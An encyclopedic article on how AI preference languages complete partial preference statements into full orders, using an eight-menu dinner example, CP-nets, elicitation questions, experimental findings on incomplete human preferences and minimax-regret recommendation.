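# Completing partial preference statements into full preference orders in artificial intelligence

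## Outcomes, preference orders and the comparisons people leave out

Completing partial preference statements means turning a few remarks about what a person likes into a ranking of everything they could choose. Someone planning dinner might tell a recommendation program "I prefer fish to meat" and "with fish, white wine". These remarks cover only dishes and wines, but the program has to pick a whole meal, including dessert. Since the early 1990s, researchers in artificial intelligence have designed formal languages for such remarks and rules for deriving a full ranking from them. They call these rules completion principles. Different principles can produce different rankings from the same remarks, so the choice of principle can change what the program recommends.

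### Eight menus

One small example recurs in this literature. A diner chooses fish or meat as the main dish, white or red wine to go with it, and ice cream or cake to finish, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 menus. The usual numbering is that of da Silva Neves and Kaci (2009), in *A Psychological Study of Comparative Non-monotonic Preferences Semantics*:

| Dish and wine | With ice cream | With cake |
|---|---|---|
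| Fish, white wine | t0 | t1 |
| Fish, red wine | t2 | t3 |
| Meat, white wine | t4 | t5 |
| Meat, red wine | t6 | t7 |

Each outcome's number, written in binary, gives the main course, wine and dessert in that order. Fish, white wine and ice cream are 0, and meat, red wine and cake are 1, so t5 (101) is meat, white wine and cake.

The variables in the example are dish, wine and dessert. An outcome has a value for every variable, so each of the eight menus is an outcome. "Fish" is a description shared by four outcomes (t0 to t3). A preference statement compares descriptions. "I prefer fish to meat" compares four menus with the other four, and "with fish, white wine" compares t0 and t1 with t2 and t3. Kaci (2012), in *A Postulate-Based Analysis of Comparative Preference Statements*, assumes that the set of outcomes is finite and that every combination is feasible. The second assumption is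 a simplification, since some combinations may be unavailable in a real restaurant.

### Orders and levels

The formal treatment starts from a single relation, "at least as good as", written ≽. For two menus x and y there are two things to check, whether x ≽ y and whether y ≽ x. If only x ≽ y holds, x is strictly better, written x ≻ y. If both hold, the menus tie. If neither holds, they are incomparable. (The symbol ∼ is a trap for anyone who reads the original papers. It marks incomparable outcomes in da Silva Neves and Kaci, and equally good ones in Brafman and Domshlak (2008), in *Preference Handling*, a tutorial on the field.)

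Four properties separate the kinds of order:

- Reflexive: every outcome is at least as good as itself.
- Transitive: if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- Antisymmetric: two different outcomes never tie.
- Complete: for any two outcomes, x ≽ y or y ≽ x.

A preorder is a reflexive and transitive relation. A partial order is a preorder that is also antisymmetric, and a total preorder is one that is also complete. A total order is both antisymmetric and complete, so it is a strict ranking from first to last. *A Catalogue of Properties of Binary Relations* (2026) gives these definitions, under which a partial order may contain incomparable pairs but need not. Patel (2016), in *Preference Handling in Decision-Making Problems*, uses "partial" more narrowly, for orders with at least one incomparable pair.

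Suppose a diner has compared only three of eight menus, ranking t1 above t3 and t3 above t7. By transitivity, t1 also ranks above t7. This gives a partial order that settles only three of the 28 pairs of menus.

A total preorder settles all 28, and it has a convenient picture as a stack of levels. Every outcome sits on exactly one level and no level is empty. Outcomes on the same level tie, and an outcome on a higher level beats everything below it. A diner who cares most about having fish, then about white wine with the fish, and about nothing else has this total preorder:

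| Level | Menus |
|---|---|
| 1 (best) | t0, t1 |
| 2 | t2, t3 |
| 3 | t4, t5, t6, t7 |

Of the 28 pairs, 20 have a winner and 8 are ties. The levels only rank the outcomes, so the picture doesn't show whether the step from level 1 to level 2 matters more to the diner than the step from level 2 to level 3.

### Ties and incomparable pairs

In everyday speech, "neither is better" can mean that two outcomes are tied or that they are incomparable. A diner who enjoys cake and ice cream equally has a tie between t0 (fish, white wine, ice cream) and t1 (fish, white wine, cake). Another diner prefers fish to meat and red wine to white, but cannot say which preference matters more. For that diner, t0 and t6 (meat, red wine, ice cream) are incomparable.

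A small improvement to one option shows the difference between being indifferent and being unable to compare. If the restaurant adds a free coffee to t0, which both diners would enjoy, the first diner now prefers t0 to t1, because any gain breaks a tie. The second may still be unable to rank t0 and t6.

Which of the two situations applies depends on the person. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) gives the example of a consumer comparing a bundle of three apples and four oranges with a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. The consumer may be indifferent between the two bundles or may have no preference relation between them, and the difference between apples and oranges does not determine which. Economists who infer preferences from purchases usually assume completeness, which by definition rules out the absence of a preference relation.

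In a total preorder, denying that t3 is at least as good as t1 is equivalent to saying that t1 is better. *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements* (2025) relies on this equivalence to leave negated statements out of its formal language. The equivalence fails if the diner cannot compare t1 and t3, because the denial is then true even though t1 is not better.

Treating every missing comparison as a tie can violate transitivity. Suppose a diner has said only that menu t1 is better than menu t5, and has not compared t6 with either. If t6 tied with both, t1 would tie with t5, which contradicts the diner's statement. A full preference order must therefore place t6 above t1, level with t1, between t1 and t5, level with t5, or below t5. All five total preorders are consistent with the statement, which gives no basis for choosing among them.

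Some comparisons are missing only because nobody has asked about them yet. Pini, Rossi and colleagues (2011), in *Incompleteness and incomparability in preference aggregation*, call this incompleteness and distinguish it from incomparability. A program that fills in such a comparison is making a guess that one more question could check. But if the diner really cannot compare two menus, there is no answer for the guess to match.

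### How fast the comparisons multiply

A waiter could ask for a full ranking of eight menus. This becomes impractical with more variables, because each new yes-or-no variable doubles the number of outcomes.

| Yes-or-no variables | Outcomes | Pairs | Comparisons needed to sort, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 28 | at least 16 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 523,776 | at least about 8,770 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 550 billion | at least about 19.5 million |

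With n such variables there are N = 2ⁿ outcomes and N(N − 1)/2 pairs. The last column is smaller because transitivity makes many questions unnecessary. For example, someone who ranks t1 above t3 and t3 above t7 need not compare t1 with t7. But N outcomes have N! possible strict rankings (N × (N − 1) × … × 1), and asking which of two outcomes is better is never guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining rankings. No method can therefore guarantee to find the right one in fewer than log₂(N!) questions, or about 8,770 for 1,024 outcomes. At ten seconds a question, that would take a little over 24 hours without a break.

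Even this figure assumes that a person can compare any two outcomes. Incomparable pairs take away the saving from transitivity, and in the extreme case, where no outcome is preferred to any other, the only way to establish this is to ask about every pair. Kaci concludes that a language that requires people to assess the complete set of outcomes directly is infeasible, and adds that people's mental limits make them unwilling to go through all the pairs.

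### From a statement to an answer

Programs that work from statements avoid the full interrogation. Their work falls into four steps:

1. **Ask.** The person supplies a few statements, such as "I prefer fish to meat".
2. **Read.** The program turns each statement into claims about particular outcomes. There are sixteen ways to pair a fish menu with a meat menu, and readings differ over which of the sixteen the statement settles.
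3. **Fill.** The program places whatever the claims leave open. Even if every fish menu beats every meat menu, the six pairs among the fish menus and the six among the meat menus remain.
4. **Answer.** The program uses the resulting order to reply to a query: which outcome is best, or which of two is better.

Brafman and Domshlak divide much the same process into different steps. In their scheme, a person makes statements in a language, an interpretation function maps the set of statements to a model (an order over the outcomes), and algorithms answer queries about the model. The interpretation function covers both reading and filling. They also allow the model to be a partial order, in which case the program only has to add the comparisons that follow by transitivity.

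The term "completion principle" covers the same two steps, reading a statement and filling the gaps. Kaci applies it to whatever a language uses to compute a preference relation from a set of statements. Da Silva Neves and Kaci call the "everything else being equal" reading a principle, and later give the same name to a rule for placing outcomes on levels. The filling can change while the reading stays the same, as one of their own examples shows. It has three statements: with fish, white wine is preferred to red; with red wine, cake is preferred to ice cream; with meat, red wine is preferred to white. They keep the reading fixed, so that every menu on the preferred side of a statement ranks above every menu on the other side, and fill the gaps in two ways. In one result, t7 (meat, red, cake) shares the top level with t0 and t1. In the other, it is one level below them. No statement connects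 t7 with t0 or t1, so the difference comes entirely from how the gaps are filled.

Programs can also fill gaps without indicating that they have. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four language models questions that the stated preferences did not settle. Some compared two bundles of items, neither of which was better item by item. All four models almost always ranked the bundles by their most preferred item, even when this put a single item above a bundle of twenty, and few responses identified this as an assumption.

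Other questions asked whether one item beat another in a partial order. The sound method is to look for a chain of stated comparisons from one item to the other, and to call the pair incomparable if no chain runs in either direction. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to pick a winner where no chain existed, sometimes after counting how many items each option beat directly. GPT-5.2 and the open model OSS-120B stopped searching too early and called pairs incomparable when a chain did connect them. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the error rates are mostly of historical interest. The unstated use of the best-item rule is more informative, because it completes the preference order by a principle nobody chose.

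### Why a program may want the full order

A partial order would often be enough if the only query were which outcome is best. The case for a total preorder is that, as Da Silva Neves and Kaci point out, the best menus may no longer be available, and the program must then find the ones immediately below them. The three levels shown earlier make this easy. If the kitchen runs out of white wine, t0, t1, t4 and t5 are ruled out, and t2 and t3 are the best of what remains.

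By contrast, suppose a diner has stated only that t1 beats t3 and t3 beats t7. Six of the eight menus then have nothing ranked above them, so any of the six could be the best. If t1 is removed, nothing ranks above t3, so it joins the other five. There are again six candidates, and the diner's statements give no basis for choosing among them.

Da Silva Neves and Kaci call a complete preorder necessary in such cases. That is too strong as a general rule, since a partial order with enough of the right comparisons can also yield a clear runner-up. Brafman and Domshlak argue that casual users are unlikely to supply the information a total order requires, and that many tasks don't require comparing every pair. A total preorder guarantees an answer to every query about two outcomes, but some of those answers come from the completion principle rather than the diner.

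### Where the field comes from

Philosophers studied preference statements long before AI researchers did. Aristotle discussed the structure of preferences in Book III of the *Topics*, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, and Sören Halldén (1957) and Georg Henrik von Wright (1963) developed the first complete systems of preference logic. In AI, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman introduced a logic of relative desire in 1991 that interpreted preference statements with everything else held equal. Other researchers in the 1990s borrowed from non-monotonic reasoning, the study of inferences that new information can cancel, so that a general preference for fish could coexist with an exception for red wine. *CP-nets*, a 2004 paper by Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, introduced the most influential language, which represents conditional preferences as a graph.

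The philosophers and the AI researchers mostly worked apart. In *From Preference Logics to Preference Languages, and Back*, Bienvenu, Lang and Wilson (2010) attributed this partly to the philosophers' interest in axioms and the AI researchers' interest in computation. They also showed that several AI languages, including CP-nets, are fragments of a single logic in von Wright's tradition. Kaci (2011) brought the main languages together in one book, *Working with Preferences*, and concluded that each has its merits but none handles every problem of representing what people want.

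## Why people cannot state a full preference order

A gap in someone's stated preferences can have several causes. There may be too many options to compare, or comparing them may take more effort than the result is worth. The person may have no preference until someone asks, and form one while answering. Or the person may have thought about both options and still have no preference, because each is better in a different way. All four causes leave the same silence in what a diner tells a program, but they predict different things when a waiter asks about a missing pair:

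| Explanation | What happens when someone asks about a missing pair |
|---|---|
| Too many options | The person answers easily and gives the same answer next time. |
| Too much effort | The person skips the question or answers carelessly. Answers vary at random, mostly between options of similar value, and become steadier when more is at stake. |
| Preference formed by the question | The person answers, but the answer depends on the wording or the type of question. |
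| No preference | The person says "I don't know", even with time to think and a reason to answer. A small improvement to one option doesn't settle the matter. |

More than one explanation can apply to the same person. A diner might never have thought about t4 and t5 (meat and white wine, with ice cream or cake) and also be truly unable to rank t0 (fish, white wine and ice cream) against t6 (meat, red wine and ice cream).

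### Too many options, too little reason to compare them

People cannot state a full preference order partly because the number of pairs to compare grows quickly with each added variable. Some single pairs are also hard to compare, and someone who ranks a short list may rank it differently a few minutes later.

*Time after time, the best–worst scaling method is more reliable than ranking* (Liang, Glover and Hawkins, 2026) tested how steady such rankings are. The study used ten life values, such as benevolence, hedonism and power, because people's values normally change over years, so a difference within minutes is unlikely to reflect a real change in values. One group of 101 people ranked the ten values twice in one sitting. Another 100 people twice completed a best–worst task, in which they picked the most and the least important value from each of eleven lists of five or six values. Every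 value appeared six times, and its score was its "most important" picks minus its "least important" picks, divided by six. The ten values were then ordered by score.

The researchers measured agreement between the two attempts with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for exactly reversed ones. It averaged 0.47 for ranking and 0.69 for best–worst choices. Ten values make 45 pairs, so a tau of 0.47 means that about 12 pairs switched order. Some of the switching came from changes in wording, since a third of the participants saw "benevolence" in one attempt and "helpful, honest, forgiving" in the other. Where the wording stayed the same, tau averaged 0.55 for ranking and 0.82 for best–worst choices, but a tau of 0.55 still means that about ten pairs switched.

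The middle of the ranking was the least stable. Participants put a different value in sixth place the second time in 81% of cases, compared with 54% for first place and 62% for last. This fits the effort explanation quite well, since people have little reason to work out which of two middling values matters more. Ties probably contribute too. The ranking task didn't allow them, whereas a typical participant's best–worst scores fell on only about seven distinct levels. When a program asks for a strict ranking, people may therefore break many ties arbitrarily.

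Some of the extra reliability of best–worst choices may come from the larger number of judgments, which lets careless answers cancel out, rather than from the ease of picking extremes. Each best–worst score pools six appearances of the same value, and the task took 8.6 minutes on average, compared with 4.6 for ranking.

Even one comparison can be hard. *Preferences as fairness judgments* (Rogowski and John, 2024) gives the example of a survey that asks people to value deafness or paraplegia against good health. To answer properly, respondents would have to imagine how the condition affects their mood, which of their projects they could still pursue and what burden they would place on others, then weigh all of this together. Choosing from a menu is much simpler, but diners also gain much less from deciding whether they prefer t5 to t6, particularly if they are unlikely to choose either.

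### Preferences formed by the question

The explanations so far assume that people already have a preference, or would form one after a little more thought. Since the 1970s, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein, John Payne, James Bettman, Eric Johnson and other researchers have argued instead that people construct many preferences when asked for them, from whatever the situation makes salient, including the other options on offer, the wording of the question and the form the answer must take. Liang and colleagues contrast this with the older view that people carry a stable internal ranking, which each method measures with some error.

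The main evidence for construction consists of preference reversals, in which one way of asking favours option x and an equivalent way favours option y. Lichtenstein and Slovic reported an early case in 1971, with gambles that people either chose between or bid for. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, describe a later one from a 1988 study by Amos Tversky and colleagues. It concerned two hypothetical programs for a polluted beach:

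- Complete clean-up, at $750,000 a year.
- Partial clean-up, at $250,000 a year.

One group of 104 people chose between the programs directly, and 48% chose the complete clean-up. A second group of 170 people did a matching task, in which they saw the two programs with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally good. Suppose the missing figure is the cost of the partial clean-up. Someone who writes $400,000 finds the partial clean-up as good as the complete one at that price, so they must prefer the partial clean-up at $250,000. Someone who writes $100,000 must prefer the complete clean-up. Only 12% of the matching group gave answers that favoured the complete clean-up.

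Tversky and colleagues had predicted the direction of this gap, expecting the more prominent attribute, here the pollution, to carry more weight when people choose than when they match. The two groups contained different people, so the experiment didn't show that any individual was inconsistent. But if the groups were alike, at least 36 people in every 100 would choose the complete clean-up when asked directly and give a matching figure that implies the opposite choice.

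This is a problem for any method that treats answers as readings of a stored order. Such a method can handle random errors, which cancel out as answers accumulate. But the beach result is a systematic difference between two reasonable questions, and asking either one more often would only measure the same gap more precisely. There is no neutral third question that would show which of the two gives the correct order. For the diner, one program might ask for a choice between t0 and t6, while another asks how much cheaper t6 would have to be to match t0. The two programs could record opposite preferences, and each would then complete its own order without detecting a problem.

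Researchers now generally accept that reversals occur. According to Cailloux and Destercke, some sceptics tried to attribute them to flaws in the experiments but were eventually convinced, although researchers still disagree about the best explanation. Whether reversals make a preference order incomplete depends on how preference is defined. Cailloux and Destercke require an attraction that stays the same over a reasonable time and under irrelevant changes of context. By that standard, people whose answer changes with the type of question have no preference between the two programs, so their order is incomplete. If preference is instead defined for one type of question, such as direct choice, the order may be complete, but only for that type of question, and one can rarely assume that users of a recommendation program will always see their options in the same form.

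Preferences about health seem more stable. *Impact of discussion on preferences elicited in a group setting* (Stein, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2006) asked fifteen people who did not work in health care to value 41 descriptions of ill health over five meetings. It used the standard gamble, which finds the risk of death a person would accept for a chance of full health instead of life in the described state. After giving their answers privately, the participants saw and discussed one another's values and could then revise their own. They changed only 16 of 441 answers (3.6%), and 13 of those changes were of 0.1 or less on a scale where full health counts as 1. If the participants had been making up their answers on the spot, hearing other people's reasons should have changed many of them.

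Seven of the fifteen participants changed at least one answer, and Stein and colleagues concluded that preferences may form during questioning for a minority of people. They found a similar proportion in earlier work. Shiell and colleagues asked 42 people to value two health states more than once. About a third changed their answers and suggested that the interview had made them think more deeply about their values. Ryan and San Miguel expected people to give less settled answers about unfamiliar options. But when they asked people to value a supermarket, a dental practice and a bowel cancer screening test three times, three weeks apart, preferences about the screening test were, if anything, the most complete.

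Fifteen people with an average age of 64, most of them well educated, are a weak basis for a general conclusion. The health studies also repeated one type of question, while Tversky and colleagues compared two types in the beach experiment. The findings are compatible because someone can answer each type of question consistently and still contradict themselves between the two. Together they suggest that a program that always asks in the same way will often get stable answers, but that those answers may still depend on how it asks.

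### Options that a person cannot rank

The remaining possibility is that a person understands both options, has had time to think, and still prefers neither. The usual formal model, which *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) calls the dominant tradition, represents such a person by a set of utility functions instead of just one. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If U is the set of functions, then

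x ≽ y if and only if u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in U.

Take the diner who prefers fish to meat and red wine to white but can't say which matters more. One function gives two points for fish and one for red wine, and the other gives one point for fish and two for red wine:

| Menu | Dish counts double | Wine counts double |
|---|---|---|
| t2: fish, red wine, ice cream | 3 | 3 |
| t0: fish, white wine, ice cream | 2 | 1 |
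| t6: meat, red wine, ice cream | 1 | 2 |

Both functions score t2 highest, so the diner prefers it to the other two menus. They rank t0 and t6 in opposite orders, so those two are incomparable. A free coffee worth half a point would raise t0's scores to 2.5 and 1.5, but the functions would still rank the two menus in opposite orders. With a single function, the order would be complete.

Testing for this is hard because most experiments make people choose. A participant who can't compare two options picks one anyway, and the record looks the same as for an easy choice. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) objects to forced comparisons in general because they give a choice made under conflict or indifference the same authority as a decisive judgment. Adding a "don't know" button creates a different problem, since people may press it just to save effort.

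Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, found a way to let people decline to rank options without losing money. In an online study with over 1,300 participants, they offered pairs of gambles on whether the Merriam-Webster dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $14 if it was not a verb and $2 if it was, while another paid $9 and $11 respectively. For each pair, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank the two the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them.

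Participants' answers affected their pay only indirectly. The researchers used the answers to estimate what kinds of gamble each person liked, then used the estimate to pick a gamble from a choice the person had never faced, and paid out that gamble. They left "don't know" answers out of the estimate. Participants therefore had a reason to state any preference they had, which would improve the estimate, and to say when they had none, because a guess might make it less accurate. These incentives were mild, as only one participant in ten received a bonus and most never looked up the details of the procedure.

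In the main sample of 639 people, 39% said "don't know" at least once in 50 comparisons. These people gave that answer for 3.3 pairs on average, so it made up about 3% of all comparisons. Participants seem to have understood the difference between a tie and a missing preference. When the experiment paired a gamble with itself, 93% called it a tie and fewer than 1% said "don't know".

Several details suggest that most "don't know" answers came from a real inability to compare. They took slightly longer than stating a preference (10.5 seconds against 8.8), whereas people skipping questions would be expected to answer faster, though a gap of this size could be due to chance. People also tended to report ties between gambles with similar payoffs and to say "don't know" when the payoffs were far apart, so that choosing one meant giving up a lot in one case to gain a lot in the other. Uncertainty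 about the odds does not explain much, since 37% of new participants still said "don't know" at least once when Nielsen and Rigotti told them the exact probabilities. People seem to struggle mainly with deciding how much risk they want to take.

In another test with 200 people, the share who said "don't know" at least once rose to 76%. Nielsen and Rigotti take this to suggest that 39% is a lower bound. But some of the new pairs replaced payoffs with unknown amounts, and two expressed the payoffs through deliberately convoluted arithmetic. About half the participants gave up on each of the convoluted pairs. These results are good evidence that people decline to choose when a comparison lacks information or is laborious, but weaker evidence that they decline because their tastes conflict.

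In another version, the same 639 people had to choose one gamble from every pair. In 14% of the cases where they had stated a strict preference, they chose the other gamble, and 95% of participants did this at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that these reversals come from gaps in people's preferences that they don't notice. As evidence, they show that the pairs with the most reversals were also those on which other participants most often said "don't know". But carelessness or learning during the experiment could also produce reversals on difficult pairs, so the 95% is much less reliable than the 39%.

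Gambles might be a special case because they involve risk. Gerasimou (2021), in *Model-Rich Approaches to Eliciting Weak Preferences*, removed the risk and used pairs of gift cards for shops, cafés and restaurants, each pair worth £20. After exclusions, 273 people worked through 50 lists of two, three or four pairs. They could tick one pair, several or all of them, and 135 of them could instead select "I'm not choosing now". Everyone started with £2.40 and knew that a random draw would pick one of the lists for their reward:

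- Those who had ticked everything on that list received one of its pairs at random and kept the £2.40.
- Those who had ticked only some of the pairs could now take any pair on the list, but lost £1.20 if they took one they hadn't ticked.
- Those who had deferred could now choose freely, at a cost of 30p.

Ticking every option is therefore safe for someone who is indifferent but risky for someone with a favourite. Deferring has a small drawback, but it gives more time to someone who can't decide.

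Gerasimou looked at each person's choices across all the lists to separate indifference from indecision. One model assumes that people choose only when some option is at least as good as everything else on the list, and defer otherwise. Under this model, if two gift-card pairs tie, a person ticks both or neither whenever they appear together. If the person can't compare them, they tick neither when both are on the list. A second model assumes that people tick every option that no other option on the list beats. Indecision then shows up as inconsistency, where a person chooses A over B on one list but chooses B from another list that also contains A. This second test is less conclusive, because the same behaviour also fits someone who has no ties, only incomparable pairs.

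The most recent summary of the experiment, *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026), reports that these two models of indecision and ordinary utility maximization together explain about 55% of participants well, missing at most about five of each person's 50 decisions. A complete order with ties fits 33% of participants best, and incomplete preferences fit 22% best. The first model of indecision fits 37 people best, 30 of whom showed both ties and incomparable pairs. The second model, which is less conclusive, fits 23 people best, 16 of whom showed both.

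The two groups differed greatly, which the overall percentages do not show. A complete order best described 61 of the people who had to choose every time, and incomplete preferences best described 16. Among those who could defer, a complete order best described 30 and incomplete preferences 44. Forcing people to choose thus makes them appear to have a complete order about twice as often. It also makes their choices less coherent. Ignoring deferrals, 4% of the forced group made choices that fitted a single complete order perfectly, compared with 13% of the other group. Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues had already found a similar effect in an experiment where people could choose only one option at a time.

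People don't seem to have deferred because they had too many options. They deferred on 12% of the lists with two pairs, 7% of those with three and 4% of those with four, perhaps because a longer list is more likely to contain a clear favourite. They don't seem to have deferred to finish the task quickly either. The average deferral took about 6 seconds on the shortest lists and 13 on the longest, and people often had to scroll to the bottom of the list to reach the button.

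Some participants who could not compare options at the start of the session may have formed preferences during it. Gerasimou split the 50 decisions in half and looked at the 74 people in the free group whom the models explained well. Of these, 17 moved from an incomplete-preference model in the first half to a complete order in the second, while 8 moved in the other direction. This is only tentative evidence, because 25 decisions are not many for identifying a model.

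*Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) tested another defence of complete preferences, that people have a full order of an unusual kind that the standard models miss. It studied choices under uncertainty, using a method that identifies all the behaviour compatible with broad classes of complete preferences. Choices that violated the standard theory were often incompatible with these broader classes too. Halevy and colleagues attribute some of people's deliberate randomizing to indifference and some to hedging, and take the rest as evidence of incomplete preferences.

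### Which explanations leave an order to recover

If a diner has not got round to comparing most pairs of dishes, they still have a full preference order, and a completion principle tries to reconstruct it from their few statements. If comparing is too much effort, the principle tries to reconstruct the order the diner would reach after some thought, so a hurried answer is a poor check on the result. In both cases the order may contain ties, which a strict ranking would wrongly break.

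If the questioning forms the preference, there is no order to recover before the questioning starts. An order may exist afterwards, and the health studies suggest that it can be fairly stable, but different questions might have produced a different order. In that case, a program can test its completed order only against answers that it has helped to shape.

Where no preference exists, a program can recover only a partial order. The diner prefers t2 to both t0 and t6, and a program can get that right, but any ranking of t0 against t6 is the program's addition. Nielsen and Rigotti found that their participants could rank or tie about 97% of pairs, so these additions may be few when the options are simple. They expect forced choices to approximate people's tastes reasonably well in such cases. Nobody has established a comparable figure for the much larger sets of outcomes that preference languages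 are meant to handle.

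## What people are asked instead of a full ranking

Programs that need to know someone's preferences usually ask for a few short answers. An answer such as "I prefer fish to meat" is broad but inexact. A diner who picks t0 over t6 gives an exact answer, but it settles only one of the 28 pairs of menus. Short answers are seldom both broad and exact, so the choice of question matters a great deal.

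### Four kinds of answer

| Answer | Menu example | Cost to the person | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| General comparison | "I prefer fish to meat." | Very little, since it concerns one feature | Whether every fish menu beats every meat menu |
| Conditional comparison | "With fish, I prefer white wine to red." | Noticing that one preference depends on another feature | Which wine to serve with meat, and how much the wine matters |
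| Statement of importance | "The right wine matters more to me than the right dessert." | Weighing features against each other in the abstract | How much more it matters |
| Choice between complete options | "I'd take t0 over t6." | Reading and weighing every feature | The reason for the choice, and the other 27 pairs |

Statements of importance can settle choices that comparisons of single features leave open. Suppose a diner prefers white wine with fish and prefers cake to ice cream. The best fish menu is t1, but if it sells out, the diner may have to choose between t0, which has the right wine and the wrong dessert, and t3, which has the wrong wine and the right dessert. Separate preferences about wine and dessert don't decide between the two, a limit that *CP-nets* points out for features in general. If the diner adds that wine matters more than dessert, t0 is preferred. In *Preference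 Modeling and Preference Elicitation*, Viappiani mentions TCP-nets, an extension of CP-nets that takes relative importance into account. But even an order of importance can leave choices open. A diner who cares most about the dish, then the wine, then the dessert may or may not accept the wrong wine and the wrong dessert to get fish.

Choices between complete options need the least interpretation, but they become harder as the number of features grows. Braziunas and Boutilier note in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012) that people can meaningfully compare outcomes with no more than five or six features. Their method therefore relies mainly on questions about parts of an outcome, which the person answers assuming that everything else stays the same.

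Some of their questions also measure how strong a preference is. Suppose the restaurant adds fruit as a third dessert, and the diner ranks it between cake and ice cream. The program could ask whether the diner would rather have fruit for certain or a gamble with a 60% chance of cake and a 40% chance of ice cream. A diner who takes the fruit values it at 0.6 or more on a scale where ice cream is 0 and cake is 1. The answer gives the program more information than a plain comparison does, but the diner has to think about probabilities to choose a dessert.

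### Filling the tables of a CP-net

A CP-net stores conditional comparisons in one table per variable. To build it, a program asks two things about each variable:

1. Which other variables affect your preference here?
2. For each combination of their values, which value do you prefer, everything else being equal?

A diner might answer as follows:

| Variable | What affects it | Preferred value |
|---|---|---|
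| Dish | Nothing | Fish |
| Wine | Dish | With fish, white; with meat, red |
| Dessert | Nothing | Cake |

Three answers about influences and four about values complete the tables. The reduction in questions grows with the number of variables. With ten yes-or-no variables, let each have at most two influences, and let there be no circular dependence (such as wine depending on the dish and the dish depending on the wine). The variables can then be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. The first has no influences and needs one answer. The second has at most one influence, with two possible values, so it needs up to two answers. Each of the other eight has at most two influences, with up to four combinations of values, so it needs up to four answers. The total is at most 1 + 2 + 8 × 4 = 35 answers, while a full ranking would have to order 1,024 outcomes.

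Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, prove the general formula. With n variables of m values each and at most k influences per variable, the tables have at most

(n − k)mᵏ + (mᵏ − 1)/(m − 1)

entries. For ten yes-or-no variables, the maximum rises quickly with k:

| Most influences on any variable | Answers needed to fill the tables |
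|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 35 |
| 3 | 63 |
| 5 | 191 |
| 9 | 1,023 |

The saving therefore comes from the structure of the person's preferences. If their preferences about each feature depended on as many other features as possible, they would have to give almost as many answers as there are outcomes.

The 35 answers also exclude the ten questions about influences, which may be harder to answer. To say what affects their choice of wine, diners have to think about how their preferences work in general, and they may overlook something. A program can instead look for influences by asking for simple choices between outcomes that differ in one variable. For example, it could offer a diner fish and ice cream with either wine (t0 or t2), and then meat and ice cream with either wine (t4 or t6). If the diner takes white wine with the fish and red with the meat, the dish affects the choice of wine.

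Alanazi and colleagues designed algorithms that find both the influences and the table entries from such choices alone, and proved that these algorithms need close to the minimum number of questions. Another of their results implies that with ten yes-or-no variables and at most two influences on each, some set of 35 choices can receive any combination of answers, so there are at least 2³⁵ possible networks. As with full rankings, each answer may rule out only half of them, so no program can guarantee finding the right one in fewer than 35 questions. For networks with at most one influence per variable, they adapted their algorithm to handle some missing or wrong answers.

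Even complete tables leave some outcomes unranked. In the diner's network above, nothing decides between t0 and t3.

### Asking only what the decision needs

If the program only has to recommend one menu, many of the possible questions are irrelevant. Adaptive methods choose each question in light of the earlier answers and stop when more answers could hardly improve the recommendation. A common version works with a set of utility functions, U. A set of this kind represented a diner who could not compare two menus, but here it represents what the program doesn't yet know about a diner who can. The program repeats four steps:

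1. **Keep what fits.** U contains every utility function that agrees with the answers so far.
2. **Compute the worst case.** For each available menu x, the program finds the largest loss the diner could suffer by getting x instead of the best available menu. This is the maximum regret of x: MR(x) = max [u(y) − u(x)], over every u in U and every available menu y.
3. **Recommend.** The program picks the menu with the smallest maximum regret. That smallest value is the minimax regret.
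4. **Stop or ask.** If the minimax regret is small enough, the program stops. Otherwise it asks the question that should reduce it most, and goes back to step 1.

Suppose a diner prefers fish to meat, red wine to white and cake to ice cream, and the value of a menu is the sum of the values of its features. If all eight menus are available, the program has nothing more to ask, because t3 has all three favourites. But tonight the kitchen can serve only t1, t2 and t7, each of which lacks one favourite. A real program would consider infinitely many utility functions. To keep the arithmetic short, let U contain just four, which divide ten points among the three favourites in different ways:

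| Function | Fish | Red wine | Cake | Value of t1 (fish, white, cake) | Value of t2 (fish, red, ice cream) | Value of t7 (meat, red, cake) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 4 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| **Maximum regret** | | | | **3** | **6** | **5** |

Under function D, for instance, t2 is worth 3 points and t1 is worth 9, so a diner who got t2 would lose 6. No other function gives t2 a larger loss, so its maximum regret is 6. The safest recommendation is t1, with a minimax regret of 3. If the program accepts a loss of at most one point, it has to ask something. It can work out in advance where each question would lead:

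| Question | Minimax regret after each answer |
|---|---|
| t1 or t2? | 0 if t1, 1 if t2 |
| t1 or t7? | 3 if t1, 0 if t7 |
| t2 or t7? | 2 if t2, 1 if t7 |

Only the question "t1 or t2?" guarantees a result within the limit. If the diner picks t2, functions B and C remain. The program then recommends t2 and stops, since the diner can lose at most one point (under C, where t7 is better). The diner's preference between t1 and t7 remains unknown.

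Trying out every question in this way takes too long in large problems. A popular shortcut is to ask the person to compare the current recommendation with the alternative that produces its maximum regret (Robbi, Bronzini and colleagues, 2024, *Personalized bundle recommendation using preference elicitation and the Choquet integral*).

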